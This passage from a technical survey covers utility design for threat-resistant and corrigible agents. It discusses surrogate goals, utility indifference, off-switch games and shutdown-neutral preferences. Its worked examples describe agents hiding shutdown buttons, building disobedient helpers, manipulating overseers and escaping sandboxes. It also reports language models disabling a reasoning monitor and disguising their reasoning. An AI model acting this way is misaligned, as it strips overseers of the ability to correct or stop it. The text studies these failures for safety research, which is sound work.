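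V concerns a single event, so neither Bob nor Baumann's agent needs utilities over complete worlds. But a single yes-or-no event may not be enough, because a threatener who wants more leverage could threaten to kill the agent as well as make the sphere. Baumann suggests a continuous, unbounded surrogate, such as a dislike of spheres that grows with their size, so that the threatener would threaten to make a bigger sphere instead. This seems a bad tradeoff, because an unbounded V would make the agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging and subject to de Blanc's theorem. A bounded surrogate with many levels should be enough, provided it can match the worst harm a threatener could really inflict.

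The description of the event may also have to include its cause. An agent that objects to every such sphere might waste money on preventing harmless ones, so Baumann considers a version that objects only to spheres made to carry out a threat. That agent has to recognise threats and tell them apart from offers of trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. A description of the present state that records the sphere but not why someone made it would be too coarse for this version.

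If platinum becomes cheap, threatening to make the sphere becomes more attractive, and if it becomes scarce, threateners return to the original target. Baumann proposes a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances, which is much harder for a designer to specify than a single event.

The agent may not have to value the event. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that it is enough for the agent to be as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its real goals. The agent needs a policy for responding to threats, but its other preferences can stay the same.

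### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change "safe" if it is certain to be a Pareto improvement, even when nobody can say how the original conflict would have ended. In their main example, two countries claim the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. By default, both representatives raise an army, and if both demand the desert there is a war. The countries could instead forbid armies and tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

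| Who demands the desert | Default payoffs, with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue, without armies | True payoffs to the countries, without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert with probability 0.1, each country gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average. With any other probability, neither country loses. The argument assumes that representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

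The utilities here cover only the 16 outcomes of a small game, and it is enough to ban armies and change the value of one outcome. Other games require changing more utilities. In the longer journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between two projects and share a resource, which the first robot can steal and the second can guard. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. But this might change which project the robots choose, to the other owner's disadvantage. To prevent that, the first owner gives the robot new utilities for all four combinations of projects, copied from the situation with stealing and guarding.

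*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) achieves some improvements without changing anyone's values. In its version of Chicken, two players can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree to choose between two meaningless tokens and to let the tokens determine their actions and what they pay each other. Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The structure of the game is unchanged, so the players should choose tokens as they would have chosen actions.

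This method can't help the two countries, even if they can pay each other. Their payoffs never add up to more than 2, so at (2, 0) or (0, 2) neither country can gain unless the other loses. A rescaling that leaves both 0 and 2 unchanged also leaves every other number unchanged, including −5. The improvement in the desert depends on representatives who care about a clash that doesn't harm the countries.

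*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) uses renegotiation instead. Each side's program bargains exactly as it otherwise would. The programs replace the result only if bargaining fails, and then with one that is better for both sides.

### Whether threateners would switch

The main difficulty is getting threateners to aim at the surrogate. A threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate, and people usually infer what an agent values from what it does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that this conflicts with another requirement, that the surrogate not distract the agent from its real goals. An agent that often takes precautions against death plainly values survival, but one that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them. It could waste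 some resources on prevention to show that it cares, or its developers could make its goals open to inspection.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how language models respond as the targets of threats, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burnt worked poorly. Two other methods worked about equally well: fine-tuning (further training on examples), and a procedure that uses separate prompts to have the model check the text for a surrogate threat, translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, partly because the model handles everything else as usual. It also doesn't require the model to adopt the surrogate goal. The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5 and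 GPT-4, and did not test whether threateners would change their threats.

Even a fully credible surrogate can fail if the threatener knows something the target doesn't. Suppose Alice can get $100 worth of advertisements for $80 through a friend. Burning $100 is then more expensive than buying the advertisements, so she goes back to threatening to buy them. Bob's agent could concede just as readily to a threat to burn $75, but that makes threatening Bob more attractive in general. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for a threatener who has private knowledge of how much they would lose from each threat, for example in reputation. Baumann argues that without private information, a tiny concession would be enough.

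The Center on Long-Term Risk also raises the problem that surrogate goals may have an effect like that of insurance, with people making tougher demands because they know that a failed negotiation won't harm them. Other parties who foresee this may refuse to take part, and tougher demands make conflict more likely with anyone who ignores the surrogate. In its agenda, the Center therefore considers whether an agent must adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

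## Utilities meant to make an agent accept correction

A surrogate goal changes what an agent cares about so that threats do less damage. Researchers have tried the same sort of change to make an agent accept shutdown or correction, without trying to prevent it or bring it about. They call this property corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

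- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N, the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down their goals.

Soares and colleagues expect penalties for specific behaviors, such as deception or blocking the shutdown button, to fail, because an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will search for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The designer would have to list every forbidden event in advance.

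### Utility indifference

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂. Its utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores this whole action-observation history, so it doesn't need world states.

The programmers also have a utility function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The simplest way to combine the two is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but then the agent will usually prefer one case to the other. Suppose the cup-fetching robot expects a utility of 10 from a normal day and 1 from shutting down on request, and thinks its owner will press the button with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Hiding the button lowers the utility of a normal day to 9 and the probability of a press to 0.1, which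 gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the robot hides it. If shutting down were worth 20 instead of 1, the robot would try to get the button pressed. A value of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the utility the robot expects from a normal day changed.

Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the value of shutdown for each first action:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

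U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

If the robot leaves the button alone, the compensating term f is 10 − 1 = 9, and the robot expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it hides the button, f is 9 − 1 = 8 and it expects 9 either way, so the robot has no reason to hide the button. Once someone has pressed the button, the second action can't change f, so the robot maximizes U_S by shutting down.

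In general, the expected utility of a first action is now E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, which causes two failures.

One problem concerns the agents the robot builds. Suppose it can build a helper that ignores the shutdown button, or spend slightly more effort on one that obeys it. The disobedient helper gives a U_N of 10, but a U_S of −1,000 if someone presses the button and the helper keeps running. The obedient one gives a U_N of 9.99 and a U_S of 1. If the button is pressed, f adds 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 to the disobedient helper's U_S, so that helper is still worth 10. The obedient helper is worth 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed, so the robot builds the disobedient one, because it won't accept even a small loss of U_N to keep its helpers under control.

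The other failure is that the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button implies heads, and the formula gives 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that people would press the button.

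A more detailed domain would not repair either failure. U_S already penalizes the disobedient helper, but f cancels the penalty however large it is. It would still do so if both utilities scored complete world histories. If a utility function scored only final states, those states would have to record the agent's first action, because f depends on it.

Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. They consider the helper problem harder because the last two requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser has no reason to spend resources on making its helpers obedient. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

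U_S is also hard to write. In the model, the programmers mark some of the second actions as shutdown. But an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its machinery at once, or might need days to dismantle what it has built. In such a case, safe shutdown is an event in the world that someone has to define and the agent has to recognise.

### Correction in a three-state world

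In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) considers an agent that people want to redirect rather than switch off. The agent can be in one of three states, A, B and C. It starts in B and receives a reward only for the state it is in after ten steps. After its first move, people correct it, and it must then go to A. It can prevent this by choosing "disable" as its first move, which leaves it free to go to any state. The agent accepts correction weakly if at least one of its best policies avoids "disable", and strictly if all of them do.

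| What the reward can register | Possible endings | Variants that favour accepting correction to A |
|---|---|---|
| Only the letter | A, B, C | At most 1/3, and only weakly |
| The letter and whether people corrected the agent | A after correction; A, B or C after disabling | At most 1/4 |

These fractions count permuted variants, as in the n/(n + 1) rule for power-seeking. Three different numbers can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, and A gets the highest number in two of them. With four endings there are 24 ways, and the corrected A gets the highest number in six. If ties are allowed, the bounds apply to the variants in which A is the only best ending. The agent in the first row accepts correction only weakly, because an agent that likes A best could also disable correction and go to A itself. For n states the fractions are 1/n and 1/(n + 1), so they shrink as n grows.

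Neither fraction is the probability that a real system would accept correction. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to get closer to that probability by counting only reward functions that fit an agent's training. They assume that all of these are equally likely, so training doesn't restrict the rewards of states the agent never visited. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that trained networks learn features that carry over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. If rewards depend on features such as theft, many of the counted reward functions don't fit the training. How much this weakens the count depends on whether the agent has learned any feature like "someone has asked me to stop".

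Even the favourable variants don't give people much control, because an agent that accepts being sent to A already liked A best. People want to be able to send it to any of the three states, depending on what they learn later. Suppose the reward depends only on the letter. To accept being sent to C even weakly, the agent must value C at least as highly as A and B. The same holds for A and B, so all three rewards must be equal, and the agent doesn't care where it ends up. Strict acceptance is impossible, because being sent to C would have to be better than anything the agent could reach after disabling correction. That includes C, so C would need a higher reward than itself.

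The contradiction disappears if the reward also depends on whether people corrected the agent. A designer can give a reward of 1 to every ending in which people corrected the agent and 0 to every other. But if people decide that no correction is needed, the agent can get 1 instead of 0 by tricking them into correcting it.

One commenter suggested assigning lower utility to endings in which the agent disabled correction than to those in which people left it alone. A compensating term like f would keep the utility of the latter equal to that of endings in which people corrected the agent. The agent would then have no reason to trick people, but also no reason not to, and TurnTrout replied that manipulation would still be tied for best. The commenter also described a case that no such scoring can handle. If people were going to change their minds and correct the agent at the second step, the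 agent could instead manipulate them into doing so at the first step and then erase their memory of it. Both courses lead to the same ending and so must have the same utility, yet a corrigible agent would never choose the manipulation.

Complete world states might help here because they would include any physical trace of the erased memory, so a utility function over them could in principle rank the two endings differently. Nobody could write such a function by hand, though, and scoring the path would be much easier. Another commenter noted that the impossibility proof covers only rewards for the final state. If the reward can depend on actions along the way, a designer can penalise "disable". The post calls this a "hacky prohibition", and it works in the example because the designer knows the one action to forbid. The commenter replied that such prohibitions may be necessary, because corrigibility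 is a preference about the agent's methods.

Another option is to let the reward depend on the environment's dynamics, meaning what would happen after each action. Unlike a fixed reward for each ending, a reward that compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing ranks the endings differently depending on what people intend to do. If people would send the agent to A or C by default, it loses reward for ending up anywhere else. If they would leave it alone, it loses reward for getting itself corrected. Attainable utility preservation, an impact measure, makes this kind of comparison. TurnTrout found that it sometimes makes an agent accept an off-switch, but only in a fairly narrow range of cases, such as when shutdown follows immediately if the agent does nothing.

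### Future states and everything else

Steven Byrnes takes the difficulty of these examples as a sign that the usual choice of domain is wrong. Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states, which depend only on how the world is after a plan is complete (usually long after), from all other preferences. On this view, an AI that has only preferences over future states will not be corrigible, but an AI can have both kinds, as people do.

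Byrnes sketches an AI that wants paperclips. It rates each plan by how well it fits two concepts, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two ratings. The first concept is about the future. The second covers the whole course of the plan, so it differs from "the humans will end up in control", which the AI could satisfy by disempowering everyone and restoring their power later. Byrnes expects an AI to learn such concepts from data, much as people learn what "going to the football game" involves. This design needs neither complete world states nor a fixed list of descriptions, but the concept of control must hold up in situations unlike any the AI has learned from. Byrnes considers this an important open problem.

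One reader pointed out that earlier work on corrigibility was not limited to future states, since Soares and colleagues score an entire history. Byrnes agreed and corrected the post. So utilities over entire histories were already available when utility indifference failed.

Another objection was that the future contains records of the past. If every event goes into a logbook, a preference about what the logbook will contain in 2050 can express a preference about everything that happens until then. Byrnes answered that an AI able to alter the logbook would do so, and that if no one could alter it, the AI would in effect have preferences about the whole history. Byrnes also accepted that, because the laws of physics are reversible, any ranking of histories up to a certain date corresponds to some ranking of the exact arrangement of atoms on that date. That second ranking would be unfathomably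 complicated, so, as in the example of the erased memory, utilities over complete world states could express these preferences in principle but would be useless in practice.

One commenter objected that histories may not be enough either. Suppose an AI prefers histories in which it shuts down exactly when someone presses the button. It can satisfy this preference by making sure that nobody ever wants to press it. The owner wants an AI that would shut down if the owner tried to switch it off, but if the owner never tries, nothing in the history shows whether it would. The commenter proposed utilities that depend on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Byrnes replied that a complete history includes the AI's own reasoning, so one could give low scores to histories in which it tries to manipulate people. The commenter thought this would involve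 the AI in awkward reasoning about itself.

One could also define utility over policies, which specify what the agent would do in every situation. This domain includes the counterfactuals, but it is as permissive as action-observation histories. It allows a utility function that rewards any given behaviour, or one that depends only on the size of a single number inside a neural network.

Byrnes's longest-running critic in the thread asked for a mathematical version and doubted that one would work. The critic argued that a powerful planner told to combine paperclips with human control might find plans that fit its concept of control but that people would hate. Byrnes compared the AI to someone who wants to save the rainforest. She doesn't want to fool her own idea of a saved rainforest, and would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had succeeded. But Byrnes acknowledged that two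 such people could disagree about strange cases, which a powerful AI may bring about. In a later comment, Byrnes reported being somewhat more sceptical of this line of research than two years earlier.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives an explicit formula for a corrigible version of almost any goal. Each action includes a choice i, which is 1 if the agent accepts any update to its goal that arrives during the action and 0 if it refuses. Refusing costs nothing. The new reward is

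R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × I(i = 1)

Here Q(s, a₀) is the total discounted reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes the action, refuses the update and keeps pursuing that goal. I(i = 1) is 1 if the agent accepts the update and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small positive bonus. The new discount factor is zero, so the agent maximizes only the reward for its present action.

Hudson's example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target worth 32, with a discount factor of 0.95. On the way it must pass a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless it first makes a detour to a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct route takes six moves and the detour makes it ten, and let δ be 8:

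| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If designers simply forbade it to refuse, it would take the detour. After the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It has no reason to take the detour because it evaluates every route as if it could refuse without penalty.

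This also avoids the problem in Turner's example, where the agent earned a bonus for having been corrected and so had a reason to provoke correction. Hudson's agent earns δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

This reward is a function of a model state and an action. Hudson divides the state into the agent's current goal and the rest of the environment, because a correction changes the goal and the model has to represent that change. The original goal must be "basic", meaning its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. This excludes an agent that values having its present goal for its own sake. Including goals in states is circular, because reward functions take states as input and the states now contain reward functions. One solution is for the state to contain only a physical or numerical representation of the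 reward function.

The agent must be able to observe its own goal, but the result extends to environments that it observes only partially, with its beliefs replacing the hidden facts. Designers don't have to list complete world states, but they must decide which channels may carry updates, and the agent may resist a request that arrives any other way. To make the agent build only corrigible successors, designers also need a known set of actions that would create incorrigible ones. Hudson doesn't define this set in general, but suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could serve as a rough approximation.

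Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until an update request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. The agent also has no reason to avoid an action that prevents updates if the alternatives are no better, such as when two routes are equally good and one happens to block the shutdown signal.

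In a gridworld experiment with 64 training runs per method, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another. The request arrived only 90% of the time, so these rates are about as high as possible. Agents given ordinary training accepted shutdown in 6% to 8% of runs, and a large added reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Agents that could not refuse learned to press the disabling button in 62.5% and 80% of runs. In a second experiment, agents collected fruit and could receive an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. Agents trained on the transformed goal accepted 95% to 98% of updates, compared with about 5% after ordinary training.

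Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the prompt warned them that their code would not run if the monitor caught them. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, that fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. These results are much weaker evidence than the gridworld results. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop in disabling mostly shows that they followed an instruction. The new prompt also left out the original instruction to avoid getting caught, which could explain the drop in disguised reasoning.

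### Preferences between lives of equal length

Elliott Thornley's approach changes the structure of the agent's preferences instead of its rewards. It starts from a theorem about an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it tried to do to the button. If such an agent prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed to what it expects if the button is pressed, it will prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

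Thorstad argues that whether the indifference assumption holds depends on what a history contains. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than drop it will still drop it when told to. Similarly, if a history begins with a person's request to shut down, an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and blocking the button, even if everything afterwards is the same. The request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. So the theorem doesn't apply to every agent that would like to continue its work. This restriction is fair, but it assumes an agent that already cares about what people want, and Thornley's project is meant for cases in which training has failed to produce one.

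Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down. For example, the agent prefers more paperclips to fewer if both trajectories last three steps, but has no preference between a two-step trajectory and a three-step one, however many paperclips either contains. These are gaps in its preferences, like those in Thornley's reply to the money-pump arguments, so adding a paperclip to one of the two trajectories doesn't make the agent prefer it.

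To see how this prevents resistance, suppose an agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down at step 2 | Paperclips if shut down at step 3 | Probability of shutdown at step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately at each length, and at both lengths allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip. The proof also requires that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a wheel selects won't bribe the seller to bias it. From these conditions and a rule for choosing among more than two options, Thornley proves that the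 agent never resists shutdown when resisting leaves it worse off at one length and no better off at any other.

Thornley argues that resistance nearly always takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goals. One exception is accidental resistance, such as when the most convenient place for the agent to build a paperclip factory happens to be on top of the button. Another is when surviving would be evidence of the agent's power. If the agent in the table expected ten paperclips instead of two after resisting successfully, allowing shutdown would no longer be at least as good at every length, and the proof would not apply.

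The preferences here are about trajectories in a model, which must record when the agent shuts down but need not describe the whole world. Thornley considers this simplicity the main advantage over training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown. An agent can avoid shutdown by manipulating its user or by doing good work, so whether an action counts as resistance depends on human wishes, while a trajectory's length does not. The training method even relies on the agent being unable to see or remember its earlier choices. Because the agent earns a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, its best policy is then to choose lengths at random.

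Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way to collect coins in gridworlds. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the lengths,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins collected with the most that any policy could collect in a life of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

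Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. In one gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. If the agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one, an ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offers 100 coins instead, the averages are 100 and 50.5, yet both agents score perfectly on usefulness because each run is the best possible for its length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. The loss is hard to avoid because the method's safety comes from the agent not valuing a longer life for what it could do with the extra time.

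Hudson makes the same complaint about performance and adds that the method doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a shutdown command fails once in 10,000 times, and the agent gives equal weight to surviving and not surviving. By preparing to survive, it would gain 5 units of utility if it survived and lose 4 if it didn't. The true expected value is about −4, but the agent calculates 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, so it prepares. It doesn't resist the command, but it may spend the time before shutdown getting ready to continue when it should be winding down.

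### An AI that wants to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, drops the requirement that an agent not seek its own shutdown. The AI's main goal is to be switched off, and it does useful work only as a second choice. Its designers put it in a weak sandbox inside a strong one, with an off-switch between the two. Any capability that would worry them should be enough for the AI to escape the inner sandbox and reach the switch. For example, they could set up a public web page that releases the AI from the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages, could then switch itself off at once.

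If the AI's goal is for the button to be pressed, it might press the button without shutting down, then gather resources to make sure that the press had counted. If its goal is to be shut down, it might achieve this by blowing up the world. Conitzer therefore suggests the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. This is a single event, far simpler than a complete world state, but it includes a causal connection between the press and the shutdown. A description of the final state that records only a pressed button and an inactive AI could omit that connection.

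Observation histories would be a poor domain for this goal, because the AI observes nothing after it shuts down. It could at most observe the button being pressed, and it could fake that observation. The AI has to act on a prediction about its shutdown, because it will never observe the shutdown itself.

Conitzer's informal proof of safety requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability, so that a weaker version of each is enough to escape the inner sandbox, but it doesn't require them to list possible worlds. It also assumes that capabilities don't jump past this weaker level from one AI to the next, that an AI able to reach the button presses it immediately, and that people then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by making the inner sandbox harder to escape.

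## The off-switch game when human and machine see different things

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead try to make an agent accept shutdown because it is unsure what people want. In their model, a machine is considering one action. It can disable its off-switch and act, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who then either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the human's utility u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, but only the human knows u.

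A rational human allows the action only when u is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0). Acting at once is worth the average of u. Suppose the cup-fetching robot estimates a 60% chance that the short route is worth 4 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −5 because the owner treasures the vase. Acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever u could be either positive or negative.

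The robot's deference depends on several assumptions, including that its owner rarely makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability q, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4q, which beats acting as long as q is below about 45%. But if the robot is 98% sure that the route is worth 4, acting is worth 3.82 and waiting is worth 3.92 − 4.02q, so the robot bypasses an owner who errs more than about 2.5% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

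The loss from asking must also be small. In the first example, the robot would stop asking if each question reduced the payoff by more than 2. And the human must be the only source of the information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a machine with another source may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. This assumption matters most for the choice of domain and is the least plausible one for a very capable machine.

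### The file deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A state S is drawn at random, and the human and the machine each receive an observation that depends on it. Both then get u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The payoffs are still functions of the state, but neither player necessarily sees it. The human is still rational, and asking still doesn't lower the payoff.

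In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained code for the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

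| The human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. On version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

Under the best joint policy, the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which yields (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5. The average is (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 7/4.

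So the machine bypasses a perfectly rational human whose payoff it shares. One time in four, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have refused if she had seen it. Always asking is worse because she can't tell the two kinds of code apart on version 1.0, so she has to refuse both the useful kind and the kind that crashes her computer.

If the machine could tell her the type of code, she could decide knowing both facts, and always asking would yield (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. The machine could earn the same 2 without asking if she told it her version.

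### What the human has to know

Garber and colleagues call the machine's observations redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's observations reveal. They prove that, in this case, the machine always waits in at least one best joint policy.

The robot can always defer even if neither it nor the human sees the whole state, as long as the human's observations include whatever the robot's observations reveal about the state. Suppose the owner of the cup-fetching robot watches its camera feed, while the robot gets a blurred copy, and neither can see the vase. The robot can still always defer, because the blurred copy tells it nothing about the room that the owner can't learn from the sharp feed. This holds even if the owner doesn't know which pixels the blur has changed. The original game's assumptions are therefore stronger than necessary.

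This is far less than a view of the complete world state, but it is still a demanding requirement. Garber and colleagues note that a powerful AI may have more sensors and faster computation than the people overseeing it.

Conversely, if the human's observations are redundant, the machine never needs to ask. This explains the problem raised in *The Veto Variable*, because the human's observations become redundant when the machine can learn from another source what she knows. If both see exactly the same things, always asking and never asking are equally good. In the original game, the machine strictly prefers to ask only because the human knows what she wants and the machine doesn't.

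The model still requires both players to know which states are possible and how likely each one is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes a similar assumption of common knowledge and acknowledges that it is unlikely to hold in practice.

### When more information means less deference

One might expect the machine to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can defer less. In a variant of their example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

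| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, the machine's best policy is to ask about both types. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If she sees the whole number, the machine should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two, for an average of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3. Always asking would now yield only 7/6. Seeing the second digit lets them run the code in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, but only if she can infer from the machine's question that the code is type B.

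Making the machine less informed can have the same effect. Suppose there are three types of code, worth −5, −1 and 5 on version 1.0 and 5, 1 and −1 on version 2.0. A machine that can tell them apart should ask about the first two and run the third, for an average payoff of 10/6. If it can't distinguish the second type from the third, code that might be either is worth running on average, so it should ask only about the first type, and the average payoff falls to 9/6.

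Limiting communication has similarly unpredictable effects on deference. A machine that can send a different message for every possible observation can always defer, since the human then learns everything the machine observed. Garber and colleagues construct games with fewer messages in which adding one takes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring. In other games, the machine defers less when the human can send fewer messages.

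In all these cases the machine's question may itself carry information, and a human who uses it may be unrealistically clever. But the examples in which the human learns more or the machine learns less also work with a human who ignores the fact that the machine asked and relies only on her own observation. With such a human, giving her more information can even lower the shared payoff, which may give the machine a reason to withhold information from her.

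It is unclear how often such cases arise outside constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave the question open. They argue that one could object even to a policy that maximises the human's own payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. The payoff table for the file deletion game, for instance, includes deleted files and crashes but not her wish to be consulted.

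### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds deference to the machine's utility function directly. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with the largest weight on the first:

| Utility | What it rewards | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | The machine's own move |
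| U₂, switch access | Leaving the predicted chance that the switch works unchanged | The machine's beliefs about one feature |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every sentence it utters is true, −1 otherwise | Its messages, its observation and the hidden state |
| U₄, caution | Low impact | The machine's beliefs about several features |
| U₅, the task | The payoffs u_a and u_o | The hidden state |

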